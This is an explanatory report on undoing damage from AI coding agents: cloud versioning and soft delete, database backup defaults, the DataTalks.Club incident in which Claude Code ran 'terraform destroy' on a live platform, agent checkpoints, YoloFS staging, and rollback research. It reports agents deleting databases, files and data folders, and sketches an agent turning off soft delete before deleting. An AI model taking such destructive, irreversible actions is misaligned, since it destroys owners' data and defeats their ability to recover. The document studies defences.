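| Time | Request | What an ordinary read returns | Earlier versions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Owner uploads the report | The owner's report | None |
| 11:05 | Agent uploads a new file under the same name | The agent's file | The owner's report |
| 11:06 | Agent deletes the file | "Not found" | The agent's file and the owner's report |
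| 11:30 | Owner deletes the marker | The agent's file | The owner's report |
| 11:31 | Owner fetches the 09:00 version and uploads it again | The owner's report | The agent's file and the 09:00 version |

Removing the marker undoes only the deletion, so the owner still has to fetch the 09:00 version by its identifier. A delete request that names a version erases it permanently, and AWS's *Troubleshooting versioning* states that Amazon generally can't recover versions after that. An agent that sends plain delete requests can't erase a version this way by accident, but a clean-up script that lists and deletes every version can if its credentials allow it.

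S3 leaves versioning off by default, according to AWS's *Retaining multiple versions of objects with S3 Versioning*. One reason to keep it off is the cost, because S3 stores and charges for each version as a whole object. A 200-megabyte file that an agent saves every hour would produce 720 versions in 30 days and take up 144 gigabytes. Bucket owners can set rules that delete old versions, but this gives them less time to notice a mistake.

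Google Cloud Storage has soft delete on by default, which keeps deleted and overwritten objects for seven days. Owners can extend this period to 90 days or turn soft delete off. Users can list or restore soft-deleted objects but can't read or change them. If an agent deletes files and then turns soft delete off, the files are still recoverable for the original seven days, because the new setting applies only to later deletions. If the agent turns soft delete off first, waits about half a minute for the change to take effect, and then deletes the files, they can't be recovered.

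Google also lets owners use versioning and soft delete together. When someone deletes an old version, Google keeps it in a soft-deleted state until the retention period ends. This gives some protection against the clean-up script that deletes every version.

Versioning can also recover an overwritten database backup. Suppose the shop exports its database to a bucket every hour under the same file name. The 15:00 export no longer contains the orders table, and it replaces the complete export from 14:00. With versioning on, the bucket keeps the 14:00 export as an earlier version.

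### The DataTalks.Club deletion

On 26 February 2026, Claude Code deleted developer Alexey Grigorev's production database and snapshots. Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. He gives a timeline of the deletion in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, on his newsletter, alexeyondata.

The platform ran on AWS, and Grigorev managed it with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform keeps a list of the resources it manages in a "state file". The command `terraform destroy` deletes everything on that list.

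Grigorev was using Claude Code to add a second website to the same setup as his first, which would save him perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude advised keeping the two sites separate, but he overruled it. He had recently changed laptops, and the state file, Terraform's list of what already exists, was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform began to create everything again. Grigorev stopped it and asked Claude to delete only the duplicates.

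While Claude was doing this, Grigorev copied the Terraform folder from the old laptop. Claude unpacked the archive, and the old state file replaced the new one, so Terraform's list of resources now included the live platform. Claude then suggested that `terraform destroy` would be simpler than deleting the duplicates one at a time. Grigorev let it run, still believing it would remove only the duplicates. The command deleted the database, the network and the servers.

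The setup mistake on the new laptop, which Fortune (2026) blames for the deletion, explains only the duplicates. Without the state file, Terraform had no record of the live database and so couldn't have deleted it. The database became vulnerable to deletion when the correct file was restored during a clean-up meant for a different list of resources.

At first Grigorev wasn't worried, because AWS made a backup every night at 02:00. The console still showed that the latest backup had been created, but he couldn't open it. AWS support confirmed that the request had deleted the database and all its snapshots, then found a copy on its own side that customers couldn't see. AWS restored that copy 24 hours after the deletion, and one table had 1,943,200 rows. If the copy was the 02:00 backup, it was 21 hours old when Terraform deleted the database, but Grigorev doesn't mention any homework missing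 from those hours.

Recovering a database from a visible snapshot can be much quicker. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Incident reports* describe a data loss there in April 2025, when staff began restoring an RDS snapshot at 09:50 and had the service back by 11:35. Some of that time went on getting approval to remove the database's deletion protection. Grigorev also had to upgrade his support plan to get a fast answer, which added about 10% to his AWS bill.

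Grigorev now keeps exports in S3, outside Terraform's control and with versioning on. Every night, a program restores the latest backup to a new database, counts the rows in one table to check that the restore worked, and deletes the previous night's test copy. The row count wouldn't reveal damage elsewhere in the database. He has also moved the state file to S3 and stopped letting agents run Terraform commands.

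### Backups deleted with their database

In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says he hadn't known that deleting a managed database on AWS also deletes its backups. According to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, RDS deletes only the automated backups in the database's own region, unless the person or program making the request chooses to keep them. It keeps manual snapshots and backups copied to another region. The requester can also have RDS take a final snapshot before deleting the database.

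These choices are easy to miss when an agent makes the request. In the console, a person sees them before typing "delete me" to confirm. On the command line, they are options such as `--skip-final-snapshot`, which an agent may add because the command fails unless it specifies whether to take a final snapshot.

Databases that an agent creates can also start with less protection. AWS's *Backup retention period* gives a default of seven days for databases created in the console, but one day for those created through the API or command line. Databases created in the console also have deletion protection on by default, so nobody can delete them until someone turns it off. An agent that creates a database from the command line should therefore set both options itself.

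Automated backups kept after a database is deleted still expire on their original schedule. With one-day retention, an owner who loses a database on Friday evening could have none left on Sunday. A final snapshot doesn't expire, so AWS recommends taking one even when the owner keeps the automated backups.

Google Cloud's *Delete instances* states that deleting a database in Cloud SQL, Google's managed database service, also deletes its automated backups and its on-demand backups, which people make by hand. Owners can prevent this by turning on retained backups beforehand, or take a final backup during the deletion. The final backup is kept for 30 days by default, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud SQL backups overview*.

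Cloud SQL also has two deletion settings with almost the same name. `deletion_protection` stops Terraform from deleting the database, while `deletion_protection_enabled` blocks deletion requests from any program. An agent that can't delete a database through Terraform may try Google's command-line tool, and only the second setting would stop it. The sample Terraform code in Google Cloud's *Manage standard backups* sets `deletion_protection` to `false`, so anyone who copies it without editing it gets a database that `terraform destroy` can remove.

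| Service | Default protection | Retention | After deletion of the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon RDS | Automated backups; deletion protection if created in the console | One day or seven, adjustable up to 35 | Automated backups in the same region go unless the request keeps them; manual snapshots stay |
| Google Cloud SQL, standard backups | Final backup preselected in the console's deletion form | Seven automated backups by default, adjustable up to 365 | On-demand and automated backups go unless the owner chose to retain them; a final backup stays for 30 days by default |
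| Amazon S3 | None; versioning is off | With versioning, until someone or a rule deletes the version | S3 refuses to delete a bucket that still has contents |
| Google Cloud Storage | Soft delete | Seven days, adjustable up to 90 | A deleted bucket is recoverable for the same period, but not after deletion of the whole project |
| Railway PostgreSQL | 48-hour delay on volume deletion; backups and point-in-time recovery are off | Six days for daily backups, one month for weekly, three months for monthly | Wiping a volume deletes its backups |

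When all of these fail, the provider may still have a copy. AWS says that support may be able to recover a database up to six days after deletion, and Google accepts recovery requests for four days, but neither guarantees success. Grigorev and Crane both got their data back this way, but two publicised cases can't show how often it works.

An owner who doesn't want to depend on the provider's support staff needs a copy that survives the deletion of the database, the project and the account. Railway recommends exporting the database on a schedule with `pg_dump`, a standard PostgreSQL tool, and describes the result as an off-site copy that would survive the loss of the project. But its guide places the storage bucket for these exports in the same project, and deleting the project would presumably delete the bucket too. Storage outside Railway, which the guide also suggests, is therefore safer.

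Providers can also delete or block an account themselves. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted the infrastructure of an Australian fund with $124 billion in assets, and keeping copies in several Google regions didn't help. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024), the fund would have lost everything it stored there if it hadn't kept a backup with another company. A note added to the article reports that on 20 May 2026, less than a month after the PocketOS deletion, Google Cloud blocked Railway's account and took Railway offline.

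## Checkpoints and staged changes made for agents

Grigorev and Crane got their data back from copies held by their hosting providers. Many coding agents also save checkpoints of a project, so a user can go back a few minutes without contacting anyone. Most of these checkpoints miss some of the ways an agent can change files, and they can't reverse what it has done to outside services.

### Operation logs and hidden Git repositories

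One way to build checkpoints is to log the agent's file operations and reverse them one at a time. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent that keeps such a log. To undo changes, the program works backward from the latest operation, deleting files the agent created, restoring the old text of files it edited, and recreating files it deleted. OpenDev also gives its undo component to subagents, the helper agents that take on parts of a task, so the log can presumably include their edits.

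Like a word processor's undo list, such a log contains only what the agent's own tools record. Suppose an agent changes `app.py` with its editing tool and then runs a shell command that deletes a folder of images. The editing tool can save the old text of `app.py` before changing it, but the shell only runs the command, so the log has no copy of the images.

A hidden Git repository avoids this problem by recording the state of the folder instead of the operations. Docker's *Snapshots* describes one for Docker Agent, the company's program for running agents. Between turns, the program saves the working folder in a "shadow" repository. The user can see which files the agent changed in that turn, undo the latest change or reset the folder to an earlier checkpoint. Agentforce, the coding agent from Salesforce, saves a checkpoint after every tool call, including shell commands, so a user can return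 to the state between two commands in the same turn.

Git compares the files with the last snapshot, so it detects changes whether an editing tool, a script or a shell command made them. Docker keeps the hidden repository in its own data folder, apart from the project's `.git` folder, so automatic checkpoints stay out of the programmer's history. The hidden repository should also survive if an agent wrecks the project's own repository, as one did in the September 2026 deletion of 48,218 files.

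Programmers use a file called `.gitignore` to list what Git should leave out, often passwords, local databases and large data files. A hidden repository that follows this list has no copy of those files, and the owner may not have a backup either. It also has no copy of anything outside the project folder.

### What checkpoints cover in four products

The table compares four products, based on Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, IBM's *Rollback*, and documentation from Anthropic and Cursor. Bob is IBM's coding agent. Two of the Cursor entries are based on users' reports.

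| Product | When it saves a checkpoint | Changes by shell commands | Files that Git ignores | Databases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | At milestones, such as a finished feature | Apparently included, since a checkpoint holds all project files | No stated exclusion | Development database, if the user selects it; the production database needs a separate restore |
| Claude Code | Before each prompt from the user | Missed, unless its editing tools also changed the file | No stated exclusion | Missed |
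| Cursor | At each prompt that leads to code changes | Unclear; one user lost files this way | Missed, by one user's account | No information |
| IBM Bob | At the start of a task and before it changes files | No information | Missed | Database files missed |

Claude Code's `/rewind` command lets a user restore the files, the conversation or both. It keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. It tracks only changes made with Claude's file-editing tools, so it could not have reversed the `rm -rf` command that deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. It also skips linked files, which share their content with a file in another folder, and doesn't undo edits made by most subagents. Anthropic tells users to keep using Git for permanent history.

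Because Claude Code saves only one checkpoint per prompt, its checkpoints are also far apart when the agent works alone for a long time. If it works for 45 minutes on one prompt and makes a mistake in the last five, the only checkpoint from that period is at the start, and restoring it removes 40 minutes of good edits too.

Replit's checkpoints cover the most. They save the project's files, installed packages, settings, conversation and database. A rollback restores the database only if the user selects it under the additional options. The documentation quoted after the 2025 deletion had described database changes as part of a rollback. The new default protects records that customers have added since the checkpoint, but a user who overlooks the option when rolling back to repair a damaged database will end up running old code on damaged data. The production database has to be restored separately,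 using its own point-in-time restore.

Replit also lets users roll forward if they have gone back too far. Once they make new changes after a rollback, the later checkpoints become a separate branch of the history.

IBM lists more exclusions than the other three companies. Besides ignored files, Bob's snapshots leave out logs, archives, images, audio, video and settings files that contain passwords. If Bob overwrites a shop's product photographs while updating its website, a rollback restores the code but not the photographs. Restoring a snapshot also overwrites unsaved work. Deleting a conversation deletes its snapshots, so a user who follows IBM's suggestion to delete old conversations to free memory may lose the only way to undo Bob's changes.

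According to an older Cursor documentation page, the editor stores its checkpoints on the user's computer, tracks only the agent's changes and deletes old checkpoints automatically. In the 2026 forum thread *Include `.gitignore`ed files in checkpoint*, a user describes losing an application's entire data folder. The agent had written a test that used the real data folder instead of a temporary one. The test began by emptying its folder, so running it deleted the user's content, chat history and private keys. Git ignored that folder, and the user couldn't restore it. The user's post-mortem notes that no shell command mentioned a deletion, so someone approving the agent's commands would probably have approved the one that ran the test.

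In another thread, *Lost dozens of files*, a Cursor agent had used the command line to move all of an application's code. When the user restored a checkpoint, Cursor deleted the files from their new location without putting them back in the old one. This would happen if Cursor treated the moved files as new and had never saved the originals.

Sometimes users can't restore a checkpoint. According to a support reply in *Restore Checkpoint not an option*, Cursor shows no restore button for cloud and background agents, which people are less likely to be watching. In thread titles on Cursor's forum from July to September 2026, users also complained of missing restore buttons and an undo function that deleted files from the disk. These complaints aren't evidence of how often restores fail, but they are a good reason to test a restore on unimportant files first.

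The checkpoints in Tabnine's command-line agent don't cover shell commands either. The agent saves checkpoints while it waits for the user to approve an action, so a user who turns off approval requests has no checkpoints for undoing the agent's actions.

### How YoloFS stages changes

With checkpoints, an agent changes the real files and the program keeps the old ones in reserve. Staging works the other way round: the real files stay as they are, and the agent's changes go to a separate area until the user accepts them. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system for Linux, to do this for Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini. It works as follows:

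1. The agent sends each command to YoloFS, which runs it on what looks like the ordinary disk.
2. If the command opens an existing file for writing, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store, and the command changes the copy. If the command deletes a file, YoloFS hides the file from the agent but leaves the original on the disk.
3. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed, deleted or renamed.
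4. If the list contains something unexpected, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try a different approach.
5. When the agent finishes, the user reviews the overall changes and commits them, discards them or leaves them staged. The agent can't commit its own changes.

Suppose a folder contains `report.txt` and `notes.txt`, and the agent runs a clean-up script that deletes more than it should.

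| Event | What the agent finds in the folder | What is on the disk |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rewrites the report | New report, notes | Old report, notes |
| The script deletes the notes | New report | Old report, notes |
| The agent returns to the snapshot before the script | New report, notes | Old report, notes |
| The user commits | New report, notes | New report, notes |

Until the commit, the owner could discard all the changes and still have the old report. The commit replaces the old report with the new one, so an owner who finds a mistake the next day needs another copy of the old one to restore it.

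YoloFS keeps a journal of changes and records a return to a snapshot as a new entry, so the abandoned work isn't erased. The user can still see what the script did, and if the agent was wrong to go back, it can return to the state it abandoned.

YoloFS keeps a single map of where each file's current content is stored, and uses the journal only to inspect or rebuild earlier states. Ordinary file operations therefore don't slow down as snapshots accumulate. In a test based on real work on the Linux kernel, YoloFS matched the speed of a standard Linux file system, apart from an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS, a Linux tool that places changes in a layer over unchanged files, couldn't handle more than about 50 snapshots.

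Unlike a Git repository, YoloFS covers the whole disk, including ignored files and the user's home directory. This matters because 42% of the reports of actual harm or demonstrated attacks with a known scope that Zhong and colleagues collected involved harm outside the project. But YoloFS runs only on Linux, so it would not have protected the Mac and Windows users in the earlier incidents.

### Tests with hidden side effects and routine tasks

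Zhong and colleagues prepared 11 tasks in which an ordinary request had a destructive side effect. For example, they might ask the agent to run a linter, a program that checks code for mistakes, but this linter also deleted source files. In some tasks, the agent could have found the danger by reading a short script. In three, the command ran a compiled program with no source code available. They ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on every task, with and without YoloFS, and did not tell it to look for damage.

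With YoloFS, Claude noticed the damage and returned to an earlier snapshot in eight of the 11 tasks. In one of these, a packaging command had deleted the source code, the licence and the project's description. Claude restored the snapshot immediately, then traced the deletion through three levels of scripts. Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed ten tasks and asked the user about the remaining one.

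In the remaining three tasks, Claude read the list of changes and accepted them. A deployment script had copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original, which Claude took to be normal. An installation script had overwritten two settings files, and Claude judged the new contents "safe and expected for a dependency installation". A tool for correcting settings had reset two files. The original files were still on the disk in all three cases, so the user could have rejected the changes.

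It is unknown whether real users would have done so, because an automated program took their place. Zhong and colleagues also used tiny projects, with 10 to 41 lines of code, to make unexpected effects easier for the agent to spot. Two missing files are much easier to notice in a list of five changes than in a list of 500. The result is good evidence that agents can use information about a command's effects to correct themselves, but weaker evidence that people will catch what the agents miss.

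A comparison with Codex shows why the list of effects helps. Codex asked the user about all 11 commands, but only because its sandbox, a restricted environment for running programs, had blocked them. The requests showed the commands but not their effects, so a user would have had little reason to refuse.

The researchers also tried 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. They counted how often an agent needed a user's decision before it could continue.

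| System | Tasks completed | Interruptions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS asks for permission by file path rather than by command. Once a user has allowed access to a folder, the agent can read it with any program without asking again. Claude Code asked about most shell commands.

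The average of 0.4 decisions per task leaves out the final review, because the agent has already finished by then. If every task ended with its own commit, the average could reach 1.4, more than Claude Code requires without YoloFS. The reduction depends on reviewing a long session's changes together, which also gives the user more to read at once.

### What staging cannot hold back

Staging delays changes to files, but it can't undo the disclosure of a password that an agent has read and sent to a website. YoloFS therefore asks the user before the agent opens a sensitive file, and refuses access if the user doesn't answer in time. Users can set rules for particular folders and change them while the agent works. These controls reduce the risk of disclosure, but they can't stop an agent from misusing a file the user has let it open.

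Agents also change databases, websites and cloud services over the network. YoloFS can stage changes to a small database stored as a file on the same disk, but if an agent sends a deletion request to a database on another computer, that computer carries it out immediately.

Discarding staged files can leave local records that don't match external systems. Suppose an agent runs `terraform destroy` under YoloFS with a state file stored on the local disk. AWS deletes the database, and Terraform removes it from the state file. If the user discards the session, the state file lists the database again, even though it no longer exists.

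Zhong and colleagues suggest that other systems also let agents inspect the effects of their actions, make those effects reversible where possible, and require permission for the rest. For example, a cloud provider could hold an agent's deletions for review. This would need the provider's cooperation, since a file system on the user's computer can't control what happens at AWS.

Several agents can use YoloFS at the same time, each with its own view of the files. YoloFS doesn't resolve conflicts when two agents change the same file, so a person or another program has to combine their work before committing it.

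### Repeated payments and messages after a restore

Restoring an agent from a checkpoint can cause new mistakes, because the agent may lose its memory of an action whose effects remain. Suppose an agent saves a checkpoint at 14:00, pays an £80 invoice at 14:01, and crashes at 14:02. When it restarts from the checkpoint, its context still lists the invoice as unpaid, so it pays it again. An agent could send an email twice in the same way.

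Many services use a unique identifier to guard against repeated requests. For example, the sender attaches a reference to each payment, and if the same reference arrives again, the bank returns the first result without moving more money. This works well for ordinary programs because they resend the request they saved.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *ACRFence* why payment references can fail to prevent duplicate payments when an agent is restored to an earlier state. After the restore, the language model writes the request again and may give it a new reference. The bank then has no way to recognize the request as a retry, so it makes a second payment. Choosing settings that make the model's output as predictable as possible doesn't reliably prevent this, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the text.

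The researchers tested the problem on Claude Code, running the Qwen3-32B model, with a simulated bank that rejected repeated references. All ten runs with a restore ended in a duplicate payment, while none of the ten runs without a restore did. The bank's check therefore offered no protection in this situation. The test was small, used one model and was designed to expose the fault, so it doesn't show how often duplicates happen in ordinary use.

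Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 agent frameworks, the software that developers use to build and run agents, and found at least 45 reports of faulty side effects, with some in every framework. CrewAI users described emails going out again, LangGraph users described tools running again when an agent resumed, and n8n users described repeated charges after retries. None of the frameworks guarantees that each outside action happens exactly once.

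The survey counts complaints, so it can't show which framework is least reliable. Some complaints have nothing to do with checkpoints. In Claude Code, for example, a tool ran twice after a user approved it. But the developers of two frameworks acknowledge the underlying problem. Google warns in its Agent Development Kit documentation that rewinding a session doesn't undo external effects, and a LangGraph maintainer confirmed that tools can run again and said this is hard to fix.

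### Recording outside effects

An agent restored from a checkpoint can avoid repeating an action if the record of that action survives the restore. Zheng and colleagues propose a program called ACRFence, which would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible call, including the tool, its inputs and the response. The log would be stored outside the agent's checkpoints.

After a restore, a small language model would compare each new call with the log:

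- If the call has the same purpose, such as paying the same amount to the same supplier under a new reference, ACRFence returns the earlier response without sending the request.
- If the call is meaningfully different, such as a payment to another supplier, ACRFence blocks it and shows the earlier record. The agent can continue only by explicitly starting a new branch of its work.
- If the agent tries to use a one-time approval that it has already used, ACRFence informs it before making the call.

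In the invoice example, the agent would try to pay again at 14:03 and receive the bank's response from 14:01. It could then carry on as if the payment had just gone through, and the supplier would receive the £80 only once.

The hard part is judging whether two calls have the same purpose. A company may owe the same supplier £80 twice in one week. The comparison model could mistake the second payment for a repeat of the first, leaving the supplier £80 short, or mistake a real repeat for a new payment and overpay the supplier. Zheng and colleagues have not yet built or tested ACRFence, so there is no evidence of how often it would make either mistake.

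A simpler method may be enough when a payment already has a reference, such as an invoice number. The program around the model could create the identifier from that number instead of letting the model write one. A restored agent would then send the same identifier, and the bank's ordinary check for duplicates would work. This is harder for emails and support messages, which often have no such number, and an invoice paid in instalments would need a different identifier for each instalment.

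*AgentRewind* describes a system that avoids repeating some actions when it returns an agent to a checkpoint. It restores the steps before the checkpoint from a log instead of running them again. If an agent made a payment at step 10 and goes back to step 20, the payment stays in its context and isn't repeated. If it goes back to step 5, the system discards the payment step, and the agent may pay again when it reaches that point.

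### Restoring the files and keeping the lesson

After a restore, an agent may also repeat the mistake that led to it. If its files and context return exactly to an earlier state, the agent has no information about what went wrong. Some newer systems therefore restore the environment but keep a short account of the failed attempt.

Rollback of any kind is still rare in research on agents that keep information between tasks. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works related to such agents and called rollback "the rarest capability". They found more work on how agents collect and retrieve information than on how to correct or remove it. They describe the collection as a map of selected research, so the survey doesn't show how many agents in use have rollback.

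With AgentRewind, the agent itself decides when it is stuck. It chooses a checkpoint from a list that summarises each earlier step and writes a note on what it has learned, such as an assumption that turned out to be false. AgentRewind then restores the project folder and the context, and adds the note.

The researchers tested AgentRewind on 82 engineering assignments, each with five to 12 requirements. After each failed submission, the agent learned only the first requirement it had missed. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the agent completed 62.2% of assignments when it continued from where it was and 87.8% with AgentRewind.

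In one assignment, an agent using the smaller GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library for reading astronomical images and catalogue a set of images without changing six deliberately broken files. An agent that kept going after mistakes ran the cataloguing program with a wrong setting, which replaced the broken files with valid ones. It later created new broken files, but their contents didn't match the originals. An agent that restarted from the beginning recovered the originals but lost its repairs to the library, and still hadn't met every requirement after 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent also began with the wrong setting, but it went back to just before the cataloguing step, kept its repairs, and used the correct setting the second time.

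To find out which parts of the system mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time.

| What AgentRewind restores or keeps | Assignments completed |
|---|---|
| Files, context and the note | 87.8% |
| Files and the note, without restoring the context | 65.9% |
| Files and context, without the note | 51.2% |
| Context and the note, without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| No rewind | 62.2% |

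Restoring the context without the files did much worse than never going back. The agent's context then describes the files as they were at the checkpoint, while the folder still contains the later changes. Claude Code's "Restore conversation" option creates the same mismatch if the user forgets that it leaves the current files in place. Anthropic's developer toolkit can create the reverse mismatch, because its file-rewind function leaves the conversation unchanged.

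The improvement may be smaller in everyday work. The researchers built the benchmark themselves, and its tasks include many operations that ordinary tools can't undo, where a rewind should help most. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, AgentRewind raised the success rate from 78.7% to 83.1%. Restarting from scratch with notes lowered it to 70.8%.

A fairer test of recovery used 50 runs that had already failed. Continuing from the failed state rescued 8% of them, while using AgentRewind from an identical copy of that state rescued 30%. AgentRewind relied on feedback from the benchmark about unmet requirements, and an agent without such feedback may not detect that it needs to rewind.

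In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the agent can ask to roll back, but a separate reviewer that uses the same language model decides whether it should. The reviewer also checks the agent's progress at intervals, more often when a run looks doubtful. If it approves a rollback, another component looks for the latest checkpoint that doesn't contain the cause of the failure, so that the agent keeps as much good work as possible.

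The method, called rollback-induced reflection, also separates lessons that remain true from facts that the rollback has reversed. Suppose an agent in a simulated kitchen finds a knife in a drawer, picks it up and later goes back to a point before it opened the drawer. Knowing where the knife is remains useful, but the agent is no longer holding it. The system keeps what the agent has learned about the environment, what it achieved in earlier attempts and why the last attempt failed. It takes the agent's current position and possessions from the restored checkpoint.

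Yu and colleagues tested the method with three language models on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and general questions that require tools. For every model, its average success rate was higher than the strongest alternative's, by 3.04 to 6.57 percentage points. It lost only on the general questions with Qwen3.8-27B, where it scored 50.66% and a method that only reflects on past attempts scored 52.63%. The researchers suggest that the 24-step limit left too little time to benefit from going back.

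Their separate test of each part supports the same conclusion as AgentRewind's. On the science experiments with DeepSeek-V3, an agent with no recovery method succeeded in 67.89% of tasks. Reflection alone raised this to 70.48%, rollback alone to 69.37%, and both together to 76.75%. The combined gain is about twice the sum of the separate gains, presumably because an agent with both knows what to change and can go back to change it.

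Rolling back more often didn't help. The full method averaged 0.92 rollbacks per task in that test. When Yu and colleagues gave it a fixed review schedule, it averaged 1.17 and succeeded in only 69% of tasks. An older method, GA-Rollback, rolled back about three times per task and succeeded in 53.51%, well below the success rate of the agent that never rolled back.

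## How much a restore brings back and what it overwrites

Rolling back too far discards good work along with the mistake. How much is lost depends on the size of the unit restored (a paragraph, a file, a folder, or a whole database) and how far apart the saved states are.

Suppose an events team keeps a launch plan in a shared folder, and the storage system copies the folder every hour. At 11:05 an agent mistakenly changes the plan's budget from £12,000 to £21,000. At 11:20 a colleague changes the venue from the Town Hall to the Grand Hotel. The owner spots the wrong budget at 11:50 and restores the 11:00 copy of the file. The budget is right again, but the venue is back to the Town Hall. Restoring the whole folder would also undo the team's work in other files since 11:00.

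Let *g* be the number of good edits people make to the unit per hour, *s* the hours between the last saved state and the mistake, and *d* the hours between the mistake and the restore. The restore then removes

*g* × (*s* + *d*)

good edits. If the plan gets four good edits an hour and the folder gets 60, and the owner notices after three hours, *s* averages half an hour with hourly copies. Restoring the folder removes about 210 good edits, and restoring the file removes 14. Copying the folder every ten minutes would only reduce the 210 to 185, because closer spacing does nothing about the three hours after the mistake. When people notice damage late, a smaller unit therefore helps more than frequent copies.

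The unit of a restore can also be too small. If an agent renames a project in 30 files, restoring one of them brings back the old name in that file but leaves the new name in the other 29.

### Unsaved drafts in three browsers

The spacing between saved versions matters most for text that nobody has saved yet. An agent working in someone's browser can close a tab containing a half-written message. To test what comes back, Waghmare and Sufi typed two drafts into five kinds of web form, closed the tab, and then either opened the address again or used the browser's command for reopening a closed tab.

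| Where the page had saved the text | Opening the address again, all three browsers | Reopening the tab, Chromium and Firefox | Reopening the tab, Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere, plain text box | Nothing | Whole draft | Nothing |
| Temporary storage for that tab | Nothing | Whole draft | Nothing |
| The browser's local storage, after every change | Whole draft | Whole draft | Whole draft |
| Local storage, after the first edit only | First edit | Whole draft | First edit |
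| Nowhere, editor with formatting | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Restarting Chromium or Firefox erased more than closing a tab did. Only text in local storage survived a restart, and a new browser profile had none of that text.

The tests used different automation methods in each browser, so the difference in Safari may not come from the browser itself. They also left out editors that save drafts on a server. But they do show that whether someone can undo "close tab" varies. Only the form that saved every change returned the whole draft by both routes in all three browsers.

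### Later edits to the same file

In another experiment, Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit a small text file as an agent might, and then tried three ways of undoing the edit:

- The whole-file restore put back the saved copy whatever had happened since.
- The guard put back the saved copy only if nobody had changed the file after the agent.
- The three-way merge tried to remove the agent's edit and keep everyone else's.

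They used four versions of the file, which differed in their characters and line endings. All four gave the same result in every case.

| Later edit by someone else | Whole-file restore | Guard | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| In a separate paragraph | Original restored, later edit erased | No restore, both edits kept | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
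| On the same line | Original restored, later edit erased | No restore, later edit kept | No restore, later edit kept |

When the guard or the merge stops a restore, the agent's mistake stays in the file until a person deals with it. This is still better than an automatic restore that silently erases a colleague's work, as long as someone is notified. In a fourth scenario, the program couldn't save a copy beforehand, so it didn't apply the agent's edit.

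The four-out-of-four result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the files were near-copies of each other and the experiment amounts to one test of each situation. The later edit also always finished before the restore began, so the experiment doesn't cover a live document where a colleague saves a change after the guard has checked the file but before it writes the old copy back.

### How a three-way merge removes one edit

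A program that has only the current plan and the 11:00 copy can detect that the venue and the budget differ, but it can't determine which difference came from the agent. To do that, it needs a third version, saved just after the agent's edit.

| Line | Before the agent, 11:00 | After the agent, 11:05 | Now, 11:50 | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venue | Town Hall | Town Hall | Grand Hotel | Grand Hotel |
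| Date | 3 March | 3 March | 3 March | 3 March |
| Budget | £12,000 | £21,000 | £21,000 | £12,000 |
| Contact | Priya | Priya | Priya | Priya |

The version from 11:05 is the base, and the program compares the other two with it. For each line, let *b* be the text in the base, *p* the text before the agent's edit and *c* the current text:

- If *c* = *b*, nobody has changed the line since the agent, so the program takes *p*.
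- If *p* = *b*, the agent didn't change the line, so the program keeps *c*.
- If *c* = *p*, someone has already put the old text back, so the program keeps it.
- If all three differ, the program reports a conflict.

Using the later version as the base makes the merge apply the agent's edit in reverse. Evans (2023), in *How git cherry-pick and revert use 3-way merge*, explains that Git's `revert` command works this way. The idea is much older than Git. Tichy (1995), in *rcsmerge(1)*, the manual for an early version-control tool, gives an example of removing the changes between two old revisions from a working file. Khanna, Kunal and Pierce (2007) credit Randy Smith with developing diff3, the best-known merge program for text, in 1988.

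Real merge programs compare groups of lines as well as single ones. According to Git's manual for `git merge-file`, a conflict occurs when both sides have changes in "a common segment of lines". This rule can produce needless conflicts. *Automatic Detection and Resolution of Software Merge Conflicts* (2021) gives the example of two people who change only the spacing on a line, but in different ways.

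The more dangerous error is a merge that succeeds when it shouldn't. If two people make contradictory edits on different lines, Git combines the edits without a warning. In the launch plan, the colleague may have picked the Grand Hotel because a £21,000 budget would cover it. The merge keeps the hotel and restores the £12,000 budget, which leaves a plan the team can't afford.

A merge also ignores what happened between the versions it compares. Microsoft's *I did that merge-as-cherry-pick thing, but my change still didn’t merge correctly* describes a case in which developers changed a file on one branch and then changed it back. Git treated that branch as unchanged and took the other branch's text, which broke the product. Something similar could happen to the budget if a colleague changes £21,000 to £15,000, checks with the finance department and changes it back. The merge would find no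 change since 11:05 and restore £12,000.

### Undo commands that hit the wrong target

A documented undo command can also fail because someone else has acted in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi tested six tools for Git and SQLite in 16 scenarios, with two sets of text in each.

After an ordinary commit by an agent, Git's "soft reset" to the previous commit restored the project's earlier state exactly. But the command used identified its target by position, as "one before the latest", so when a contributor had committed after the agent, it removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. The contributor's file was still on disk, so the work was recoverable. In this case, a guard that first checked whether the agent's commit was still the latest blocked the reset.

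The reset also failed when the agent had committed in the middle of a merge. Git records in small files that a merge is under way and which branch is being merged in. The reset restored the project's files, the staging area and the branch, but not those files. A programmer who then committed again would get an ordinary commit, with no record that the two branches had been merged.

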